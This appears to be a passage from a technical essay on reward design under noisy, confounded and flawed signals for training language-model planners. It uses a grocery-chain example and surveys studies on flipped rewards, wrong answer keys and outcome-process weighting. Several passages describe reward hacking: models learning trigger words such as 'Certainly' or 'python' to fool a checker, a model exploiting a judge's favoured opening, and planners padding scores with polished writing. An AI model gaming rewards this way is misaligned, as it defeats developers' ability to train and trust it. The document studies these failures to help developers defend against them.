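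A small bias can be tolerable. For an experiment in *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020), researchers added a false bonus to one action in the past records that a learner used. With a small bonus, the records still helped it choose the better action, but a large one misled it. Similarly, the grocer's planner would still learn to prefer cautious plans if bold ones had a false advantage of less than $2,000.

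### Why the best result is mostly luck

Selection adds another error. If a developer tries many plans and trains only on the winner, the winner will usually have been lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average amount by which the best of K candidates is overstated. When the selection data are fresh, it is

(1 − reliability) × σₘ × κ

where σₘ is the standard deviation of the measured effects and κ is the average lead of the best of K draws from a standard bell curve (1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred).

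| What the grocer tries | Winner's apparent lead over the average plan | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 plans, one adjusted outcome each | $9,700 | $970 |
| 100 plans, one adjusted outcome each | $15,900 | $1,600 |
| 10 plans, nine adjusted outcomes each | $4,400 | $2,200 |

The last two rows use about the same number of outcomes. Repeating each of ten plans finds a better winner than trying a hundred plans once each, even though that winner looks much less impressive.

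A rule that accepts every apparent improvement has a similar flaw. If the noise is $6,000 a week, a plan that truly loses $6,000 a week will look like an improvement about 16 percent of the time. When it does, its apparent gain averages about $3,150 a week.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that a company can overestimate the value of the best option and still choose well, as long as it picks that option. But overestimates can change the choice when some plans have more data than others. Suppose one kind of plan is $10,000 above average on a single adjusted outcome, and another is $4,000 above average over nine. Multiplying these leads by their reliabilities, 0.1 and 0.5, gives expected true leads of $1,000 and $2,000, so the second kind is the better choice.

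Ordinary policy-gradient training also learns from plans that did badly, so good and bad luck cancel out over many fresh outcomes. But a company with few outcomes may reuse each one many times, and every pass then reinforces the same luck.

Training against a model that predicts outcomes carries a related risk. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a prediction model is accurate on average, uses data from random assignment, and is tested on separate data, yet the predicted gain from the best-looking treatment is entirely illusory. The model's errors are concentrated where data are sparse, and searching for the highest prediction leads to those areas. For a planner, data would be sparsest for the plans least like anything the company has tried.

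### Random errors in language-model training

Most experiments on noisy rewards use mathematics or programming problems, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers can corrupt those rewards on purpose during training, then use the correct rewards to measure the trained model's accuracy.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They flipped the rewards for all answers to randomly chosen questions, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40 percent of questions flipped, accuracy on a standard test rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for correct rewards. At 50 percent, the rewards contained no information and training failed. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, tolerated much less noise.

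Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a condition that fits this pattern. Let

J = P(reward 1 | right answer) − P(reward 1 | wrong answer)

With 40 percent of rewards flipped, J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and with 50 percent flipped it is zero. In their simplest model of GRPO, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σᵣ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σᵣ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and noise only slows this down. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

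They tested this by training a small model to write Python programs. It solved 12.8 percent of the test problems before training.

| Wrong programs rewarded | Right programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In theory, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy. These runs covered the data only twice, so they can't confirm that. The prediction fails if the developer penalizes the model for straying from its starting version, as Meta did with AdLlama. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that noise then lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts, because it weakens the reward signal but not the penalty.

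By this condition, confounding can also train the grocer's planner to prefer the worse plans. Suppose a plan earns 1 if its adjusted outcome is positive, and that cautious plans truly add $2,000 a week while bold plans lose $2,000. With noise of $6,000, cautious plans earn the reward 63 percent of the time and bold plans 37 percent, so J is 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26 and the planner learns to prefer cautious plans. If booms inflate the adjusted outcomes of bold plans by $5,000, those plans earn the reward 69 percent of the time. J falls to 0.63 − 0.69 = −0.06, and the planner learns to prefer bold plans.

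### How much random noise is tolerable?

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also tested flipped rewards on programming problems. When all the test results for a randomly chosen problem were flipped, average performance stayed within 1 percentage point of training with correct rewards at noise rates up to 20 percent. It was about 2 points lower at 30 percent and dropped sharply from 40 percent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites the paper as evidence that training tolerates noise up to 15 percent. Neither figure is a safe limit, because the data are consistent with larger losses. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

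The effect of noise also depended on how errors were grouped. At 10 percent noise, flipping results separately for each answer lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about 2 to 3 points, while flipping them together for all answers to a problem had almost no effect. Flipping the whole group exactly reverses the update for that problem, so the average update still points the right way but shrinks to 1 − 2p times its normal size, where p is the noise rate. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, that separate flips would only slow learning. The two teams used different training algorithms, and Plesner and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once or twice, so the question isn't settled.

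Noise in the task itself may be harder to tolerate than noise in the final score. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), researchers made an agent's tools fail at random during training. A small model coped with failure rates up to 5 percent, but at 10 percent it learned more slowly and performed worse when tested without tool failures.

### Wrong answers that stay wrong

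Random flips in the reward are a mild form of error because they don't reward the same wrong answer every time, as a wrong entry in an answer key does.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a well-known result in which a model learned mathematics from an answer key that was supposedly 100 percent wrong. They found that at least 16 percent of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking software had rejected other correct answers because of their format. After they removed the correct entries, training on the rest gave accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than training on a clean key, and about the same as rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box.

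This contamination was in another team's dataset, not in Lv and colleagues' experiment. Zhu and Kang argue, against Lv and colleagues, that real checkers don't flip rewards at random. So they also tested human mistakes, using 600 examples of questions translated into database queries. They found errors in 62 percent of them, and models trained on the corrected versions were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate.

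The model's average reward during training was 149 percent higher with the wrong mathematics key than with the clean one, so the rewards did not reveal the errors. The wrong answers came from the model's own earlier mistakes, which it could easily repeat.

The share of wrong answers that training can tolerate varies widely across models and subjects. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the answers replaced. Llama models got worse at 50 percent, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with only 10 percent of answers wrong.

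### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Errors do the most damage when a model can earn an undeserved reward by changing its behavior. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding flaws to a perfect checker of arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as in the earlier work. Rejecting correct answers written in English also mostly delayed learning, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

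A checker that wrongly accepted certain answers did lasting harm. In one version, any answer containing the word "Certainly" earned the reward. The model learned to begin with that word and still did most of its arithmetic correctly, but once every answer earned the reward, the reward no longer favored correct ones. When the rewarded word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text and make up the result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6 percent with a correct checker, 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python".

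Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers with the trigger were better or worse than average at the start. Rewarding a common trigger that accompanies bad answers undoes what the model had already learned, but if the trigger is rare, it usually disappears before it does harm.

The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. A checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one caused training to plateau. A checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side made fewer errors at first but did more damage, because it steadily pushed the model in that direction. Likewise, a baseline that overstates the benefit of only the grocer's high prices could be worse than one that makes larger errors in both directions.

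This also happens with flaws nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language-model judge that approved almost any output with the right opening. Eventually, 94 percent of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". They conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. If managers approve bold plans in booms, boldness could play the same role for a planner as that opening did for the model.

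Occasional correct rewards can help. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker in one training step out of ten, the plateaus mostly turned into delays. Preventing a collapse required using it in half the steps. A grocer could get correct rewards from randomized launches, but far fewer than the checker supplied.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the checker errs, a formula can correct the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose replacing each observed reward R with

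(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

where ρ₀ is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and ρ₁ is the share of right answers it rejects. Suppose these are 10 and 30 percent. An accepted answer then earns 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.6 = −0.17. A right answer earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns zero, as they should. But the denominator, which equals J, magnifies the noise when it is small.

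Their other method needs only ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones a weight of ρ₁ − 1, or 0.3 and −0.7 in this example. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −0.6, so the average update points in the correct direction. The developer can estimate ρ₁ during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates for existing reward models and corrected for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. These corrections assume that every right answer is equally likely to be rejected and every wrong answer equally likely to be accepted. Zhu and Kang tested the method that needs only ρ₁ on incorrect answer keys, which violate that assumption, and found no consistent improvement even when they supplied the true error rates.

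Confounding also violates the assumption. If only bold plans get the false $5,000, a correction based on the average error across all plans won't remove their advantage. The developer would have to estimate the error for each kind of plan, which is the same problem the original adjustment was meant to solve.

### Why mathematics problems are an imperfect guide

The grocer's outcomes are not unusually noisy compared with the rewards in these experiments. If half of a model's answers are right and 40 percent of the rewards are flipped, a single reward has a reliability of (1 − 2 × 0.4)² = 0.04, which is between the 0.02 of a raw grocery outcome and the 0.10 of an adjusted one.

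Egashira and colleagues scored 128,000 answers in a full training run. A ten-region chain that tries one plan per region each quarter gets 40 outcomes a year, so it would need 3,200 years to collect as many.

The models may also have known much of the mathematics already. Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.2 percent before declining. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and other model families gained little or got worse. If a model already has a skill, training only needs to bring it out, which requires much less information than learning which plans suit a particular grocery chain.

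Researchers also simulate errors by flipping each reward independently, whereas a recession affects many plans at once and may last for years. A flipped reward can be wrong by at most 1, but one extraordinary quarter can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. The researchers can measure the damage from flipped rewards because they have correct answers for the test. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents on long tasks with faulty checks, which would be closer to business planning. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

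### Signs that an outcome component is unfit

A company can test its outcome component with placebo plans, which are the old plan reissued under a new name and sent through the usual approval and launch process. A placebo's true effect is zero, so any consistent reward is an error. Suppose the chain describes 36 placebos in bold terms and 36 in cautious terms, and managers time the launches as they normally would. If the rewards have a standard deviation of $6,000, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about $1,400, so a false advantage of $5,000 would be easy to detect. The company can also estimate σ from the spread of the placebo rewards.

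An easier test is to apply the same adjustment to something the plan could not have changed. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (2021) estimated teachers' effects on students' height, using the statistical models that school districts use to estimate how much teachers raise test scores. The estimated "effects" on height varied nearly as much as those on mathematics and reading. A grocer could run this test on sales at an unrelated clothing chain in the same towns. If bold grocery plans appear to raise clothing sales, the baseline has probably missed a boom in those towns.

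Developers should also check whether the ranking of plans depends on the baseline. In the grocery data, the plan earned 5.33 with difference-in-differences and 2.5 with synthetic control. If a rival plan earned 4 with both, the choice of baseline would determine which plan received the higher reward in training. A few reversals are normal when plans are nearly equal. If reversals consistently favor one kind of plan, at least one of the baselines is probably confounded.

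As a weaker check, the developer can split the outcomes for each kind of plan into two independent halves and see whether the averages agree. Poor agreement shows that the outcomes are too noisy, but good agreement doesn't rule out confounding, because the same confounding affects both halves. With s = 2, b = 2 and nine adjusted outcomes in each half, the two sets of averages would have a correlation of 0.67, though the reliability of each is only 0.33.

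A rising reward during training is not evidence that the component works, as the wrong answer key showed. A better test is to train a second copy of the planner on the same plans with the outcomes shuffled among them. If the planner trained on real outcomes does only as well as this copy in randomized launches, it has learned nothing useful from those outcomes. If it does worse, the outcomes are misleading it.

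## How much weight should an adjusted outcome get beside a process score?

A developer whose adjusted outcomes pass these tests still has to choose w, the weight on the adjusted outcome O in the hybrid reward wO + (1 − w)P, where P is the process score. If O and P both estimate the plan's effect in dollars, and their errors are independent and don't favor any kind of plan, the best w can be calculated exactly.

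### Weighting each component by its error

Let v_O be the variance of the outcome component's error and v_P the variance of the process score's error. The average squared error of the hybrid reward is then

w²v_O + (1 − w)²v_P

This is smallest where its slope, 2wv_O − 2(1 − w)v_P, equals zero, which gives

w = v_P / (v_O + v_P)

Each component's weight is therefore inversely proportional to its error variance. For the grocer, we assume the process score's error has a standard deviation of $3,000. The last column shows how often the better of two plans gets the higher reward when their true effects differ by $2,000 a week.

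| Outcome component | Its error | Best w | Error of the hybrid reward | Better plan scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One raw outcome | $15,000 | 0.04 | $2,940 | 68% |
| One adjusted outcome | $6,000 | 0.20 | $2,680 | 70% |
| Average of nine adjusted outcomes | $2,000 | 0.69 | $1,660 | 80% |
| The same nine, with confounding of $2,000 | $2,830 | 0.53 | $2,060 | 75% |

The process score alone would rank the two plans correctly 68 percent of the time, so a single raw outcome adds almost nothing. The raw outcome still gets a small positive weight, in line with the informativeness principle. But if the outcome's weight, w, is more than twice its best value, the hybrid reward is less accurate than the process score alone. For a raw outcome that limit is 0.08, and an equal mix of outcome and process score has an error of about $7,600.

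Banker and Datar (1989) derived a similar rule for pay in *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation*. An employer with two independent measures of an agent's work should weight each by its sensitivity times its precision. Sensitivity is how much a measure changes with the agent's effort, and precision is the inverse of the measure's variance. The grocer's formula applies when both components are equally sensitive. If the process score rose by only $500 for every $1,000 of true value, with the same error of $3,000, the best weight on one adjusted outcome would rise from 0.20 to 0.33.

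Rubric scores usually run from 0 to 1, so the developer first has to convert them to dollars. One way is to fit a line that predicts past adjusted outcomes from rubric scores. These predictions lie closer to the average than the true effects do, because part of every score is error. In this example, their spread would be only about 31 percent of the spread of the process score in the table, so the best weight on one adjusted outcome would be 0.07 instead of 0.20. The resulting reward is the same mixture as before, multiplied by a constant. A developer who kept the 0.20 while using these predictions would give the outcome too much weight.

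### When the rubric repeats its mistakes

The weight of 0.20 is right for a single reward, but training averages over many rewards, which shrinks the effect of luck in the outcomes. If the process score's errors vary at random from plan to plan, they shrink at the same rate and 0.20 remains correct. But an evaluator is likely to make the same mistake whenever a plan has the same feature.

For example, an evaluator might overrate low-stock plans by $3,000 a week because they look efficient, when they earn $2,000 less than plans with fuller shelves. At w = 0.20, low-stock plans score 0.8 × 3,000 − 2,000 = $400 higher on average, so the planner learns to run stocks down. At w = 0.69, they score about $1,080 lower on average, so it learns to keep the shelves full.

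The developer should therefore choose w according to how many outcomes training will average for each kind of plan. With 100 adjusted outcomes per kind, luck contributes an error of $600, and the best weight is 0.96. If confounding of $2,000 remains, the best weight falls to 0.67, and collecting more outcomes can't raise it above 0.69. These higher weights also make each update noisier, so the developer has to keep the update steps small enough for the luck to average out.

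A planner can also learn to exploit the evaluator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as more detailed than outcome rewards but easier to hack. If the planner learned to win points with polished writing, and this doubled the process score's error to $6,000, the best weight on one adjusted outcome would rise to 0.50. Because the error may grow during training, the developer should measure it again on the planner's latest plans.

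### When both components share an error

In the usual linear model of incentive pay, according to *Aggregation and Measurement Errors in Performance Evaluation* (2004), the best proxy for an agent's hidden actions comes from generalized least squares. This method extends inverse-variance weighting to errors that are correlated. For two components it gives

w = (v_P − c) / (v_O + v_P − 2c)

where c is the covariance of the two errors. Suppose an evaluator knows how the quarter turned out and judges lucky plans more kindly, so that its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the luck in a single adjusted outcome. Then c = 0.5 × 6 × 3 = 9, which equals v_P, and the best weight on the outcome is zero. The outcome is now just a noisier version of what the process score already contains. The evaluator should score the plan before the launch, or at least without seeing the result.

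No weight can remove an error that affects the adjusted outcome and the process score equally, because the two weights add up to 1. If managers approve bold plans in booms and the evaluator also overrates boldness, so that each component overstates the value of bold plans by $5,000, the hybrid reward also overstates it by $5,000 at every value of w.

### When training changes the weights

Developers often put both components on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation. In the grocery example, the standard deviations are $6,320 for one adjusted outcome and $3,610 for the process score, including the real differences between plans. A weight of 0.20 on the rescaled outcome is therefore equivalent to a weight of only 0.12 on the outcome in dollars. To get a weight of 0.20 in dollars, the developer has to set the weight on the rescaled outcome to about 0.30.

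GRPO usually also divides the total reward by its standard deviation within each group of answers to the same prompt. If eight answers to a mathematics problem are all correct, they have the same outcome reward, and only the process score distinguishes them. The division then scales even tiny differences in that score up to the size of large ones. This happens at any w below 1, so the process score may determine many of the updates even when a developer sets w = 0.9.

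A component's influence also depends on how its reward is calculated. Lee and colleagues weighted their two components equally, but they calculated the process component from the cube of the underlying score. Raising that score from 0.4 to 0.5 adds about 0.5 points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1.7. Improving the final classification by one grade always adds 2. The process component therefore gave the model little incentive to improve its process until it was already fairly good at it.

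Even correctly scaled weights may not steer a model. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained language models to turn written process descriptions into formal models. Weighting the dimensions of quality 3:1:1 made training less stable. A Llama model did not follow the weights, and a Qwen model followed them only partly. Developers should check what the planner learned rather than assume it reflects w.

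### Training on the process score alone

A single raw outcome should get a weight of only 0.04, so a developer might reasonably leave outcomes out of the reward. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, for a model that researches future events and estimates their probabilities. They first examined 150 attempts by leading AI agents at 30 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Attempts with errors in the research or reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them.

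Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the same finding could mean that the errors they looked for barely affect accuracy, in which case a rubric that penalizes them would not improve forecasts. The sample is too small to tell. Even if the 150 attempts had been independent and evenly divided, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 10 percentage points, and five attempts at the same question are not independent.

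Their rubric has 15 criteria covering the search, the evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the model's notes. Another language model, which isn't shown the outcome, scores each stage of the research from 0 to 1, and gives −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. The researchers first trained their model, DeepForecaster, to imitate good research, then used the rubric for reinforcement learning on 680 questions. The table gives Brier scores, which are the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better.

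| Model | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market prices | not reported | 0.134 |

Most of the improvement on Polymarket came before the rubric training, from imitation and from a tool that lets the model summarize its findings and clear its working memory. The later improvement there, from 0.162 to 0.147, could be luck on 126 questions, but the gain on ForecastBench was larger. The rubric did not always help without the tool and imitation. PPO training with the same rubric then lowered accuracy on Polymarket from 69.8 to 65.1 percent, though GRPO training raised it to 73.8 percent. Chai and colleagues did not train a version on outcomes, so their results can't show which reward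 is better.

The best argument for this design is that the model could train before any of its questions had been settled. Chai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated rubric gives the same average update as the final outcome, with less noise. An imperfect rubric still gives a more accurate update if its error is smaller than the reduction in noise. In the two-plan version of the grocery example, a process score with an error of $3,000 is more accurate than one adjusted outcome, which has an error of $6,000, but less accurate than the average of nine, which has an error of $2,000.

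Training on process alone is therefore best when outcomes are scarce or arrive very late and the developer has independent evidence that the rubric predicts success. DeepForecaster's developers could get that evidence within weeks by checking its forecasts, but a company planning a foreign expansion would have to wait years for it.

### Scaling an outcome by a judge's score

A model that selects stocks gets an outcome for every decision, but most of it is luck. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha-R1*, trained a model to choose up to ten of 40 statistical signals for picking stocks. A fixed formula turned the chosen signals into a portfolio, and the main reward r was the portfolio's return over five days minus the market's. A second language model, the judge, scored the explanation for faults such as contradictions and invented facts. The adjusted reward was

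r − |r| × p

where p is the judge's penalty, from 0 to 1. With p = 0.3, a gain of 2 counts as 1.4 and a loss of 2 counts as 2.6.

This design is hard to game with good writing alone, because an impressive explanation earns nothing without a gain. Poor reasoning always lowers the reward, and lowers it more when returns are larger. If outcomes are mostly noise, the average penalty therefore grows with the noise, but the noise stays in the reward.

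The simpler formula r × s, where s is a score for the quality of the reasoning, favors worse reasoning when the outcome r is negative, because a lower s makes the loss smaller. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with this formula averaged a reasoning score of 0.71 on profitable decisions and 0.58 on losing ones. Their own formula multiplies gains by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s. They also tested the additive reward r + 2s.

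The next table applies each formula to portfolios that are equally likely to gain or lose 2, purely by luck. "Careful" means a perfect reasoning score and "careless" means the lowest possible score.

| Reward | Careful: gain | Careful: loss | Careful: average | Careless: gain | Careless: loss | Careless: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r × s | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r + 2s | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
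| Alpha-R1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Trade-R1 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −1.5 |

Trade-R1's formula has a different problem, which is that it encourages the model to take risks that have no expected benefit. Once the reasoning score is above 0.75, the formula counts gains more heavily than losses, so a careful model earns an average of 0.5 from pure luck, and would earn 1 if the gains and losses were twice as large. The additive reward avoids this because its average doesn't depend on the size of the luck.

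Sun and colleagues trained each version on Chinese stocks and tested it on Chinese and American stocks from July to October 2025. The table shows average returns, with the standard deviation across runs, and average reasoning scores.

| Reward | Chinese return | Reasoning | US return | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.90 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.77 |
| Return only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.44 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.66 |
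| Return plus score | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.96 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.76 |
| Return scaled by score | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.97 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.78 |

Training on returns alone badly damaged the reasoning, and both hybrid rewards prevented this. But neither hybrid clearly increased returns, and every trained model did worse on US stocks than the untrained one. All the runs also used the same four months of prices, so the standard deviations leave out most of the luck.

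The evidence for Alpha-R1's judge is similar. Without it, the number of signals the model selected fell from about ten to about two. Jiang and colleagues did not test that version's returns and don't claim that the judge improves returns. In 2025, the full system returned 47.9 percent on large American stocks, against 19.3 percent for holding the market, but this doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

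Scaling is most useful when there are many outcomes and a judge can recognize bad reasoning but can't tell a good plan from an excellent one. Alpha-R1's formula is safer than Trade-R1's for a careful planner because it does not reward extra risk when the penalty is zero.

### Giving process credit only after a good outcome

*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for answering questions that require connecting facts scattered through very long texts. The process score was the share of the relevant people, places and things that the model's response mentioned. A model could easily raise this score by listing every name in the text, so the researchers gave process credit only for correct answers. A correct answer earned 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for process, and a wrong one earned nothing.

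This raised the average score of a small Qwen model on five tests to 59.0, compared with 53.7 for training on outcomes alone and 53.3 for no training. Two larger models gained less over outcome-only training, 0.9 and 1.4 points. The process score helps here by separating correct answers reached by good reasoning from lucky guesses.

The design depends on a reliable check of the answer. If the grocer gave process credit only when an adjusted outcome was positive, a plan that truly adds $2,000 a week would lose its credit to bad luck 37 percent of the time. With raw outcomes, that would rise to 45 percent, and a plan that truly loses $2,000 a week would get credit 45 percent of the time. The rule also turns profit into a pass-or-fail target, which can favor gambles.

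By contrast, *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives credit for each intermediate result that passes a specific check, whether or not the model submits a valid final answer. This suits a grocer better if the checks are hard to game. For instance, a program can verify that a plan uses the right delivery times, even if a storm later ruins the week's results.

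*ConsensusBench* (2026) describes both a simple weighted average and a reward that puts the outcome first. The choice should depend on whether the outcome or the process score is harder to game. If the answer is checkable and the process score is easy to inflate, the process score should count only when the answer is correct. If the outcome is mostly luck, the developer can do the reverse and count profit only for plans that pass a basic process check. This stops reckless plans from earning rewards for lucky outcomes, but it also withholds rewards from good plans that the rubric wrongly rejects.

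### Using outcomes to check the rubric

A company with few outcomes can use them to correct the rubric instead of including them in the reward, because a rubric may have only ten or twenty weights to adjust, while a language model has billions. People can also inspect a proposed change to a rubric before it affects any plans.

*MLREF* (2026) automates part of this process. It builds a reward from several components and weights each one using a language model's judgment of its relevance and its correlation with measured performance during training. It allows for a delay between a component and performance, and smooths the weights so that they don't change sharply from one round to the next.

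The grocer would need more than eight years to do the same. With one adjusted outcome per plan, the process score in this example has a correlation of 0.18 with the outcomes, though its correlation with the true plan effects is 0.55. A 90 percent chance of detecting the 0.18 correlation requires about 340 outcomes, which would take eight and a half years at 40 outcomes a year. Estimating a separate weight for each criterion would take longer.

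Large, consistent mistakes are easier to find. Suppose the rubric overrates bold plans by $5,000 compared with cautious ones. The analyst can subtract each plan's adjusted outcome from its process score, which cancels the true plan effect and leaves only the errors. With 40 plans of each kind, the difference between the two average errors has a standard error of about $1,500, so two years of outcomes would probably reveal the mistake. The developer should correct errors of this size and ignore small discrepancies, because most of those will be due to luck.

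It is therefore better to use outcomes to check the rubric when there are too few to train on but enough to reveal a large bias. When the company has hundreds of independent outcomes for each kind of plan, putting them directly in the reward uses more of their information. Both uses require outcomes without serious confounding. If managers still launch bold plans in booms, the comparison will make an accurate rubric look $5,000 too harsh on bold plans. The company should therefore check the rubric against randomized launches, because a false correction would affect the score of every later plan, including those it never carries out.
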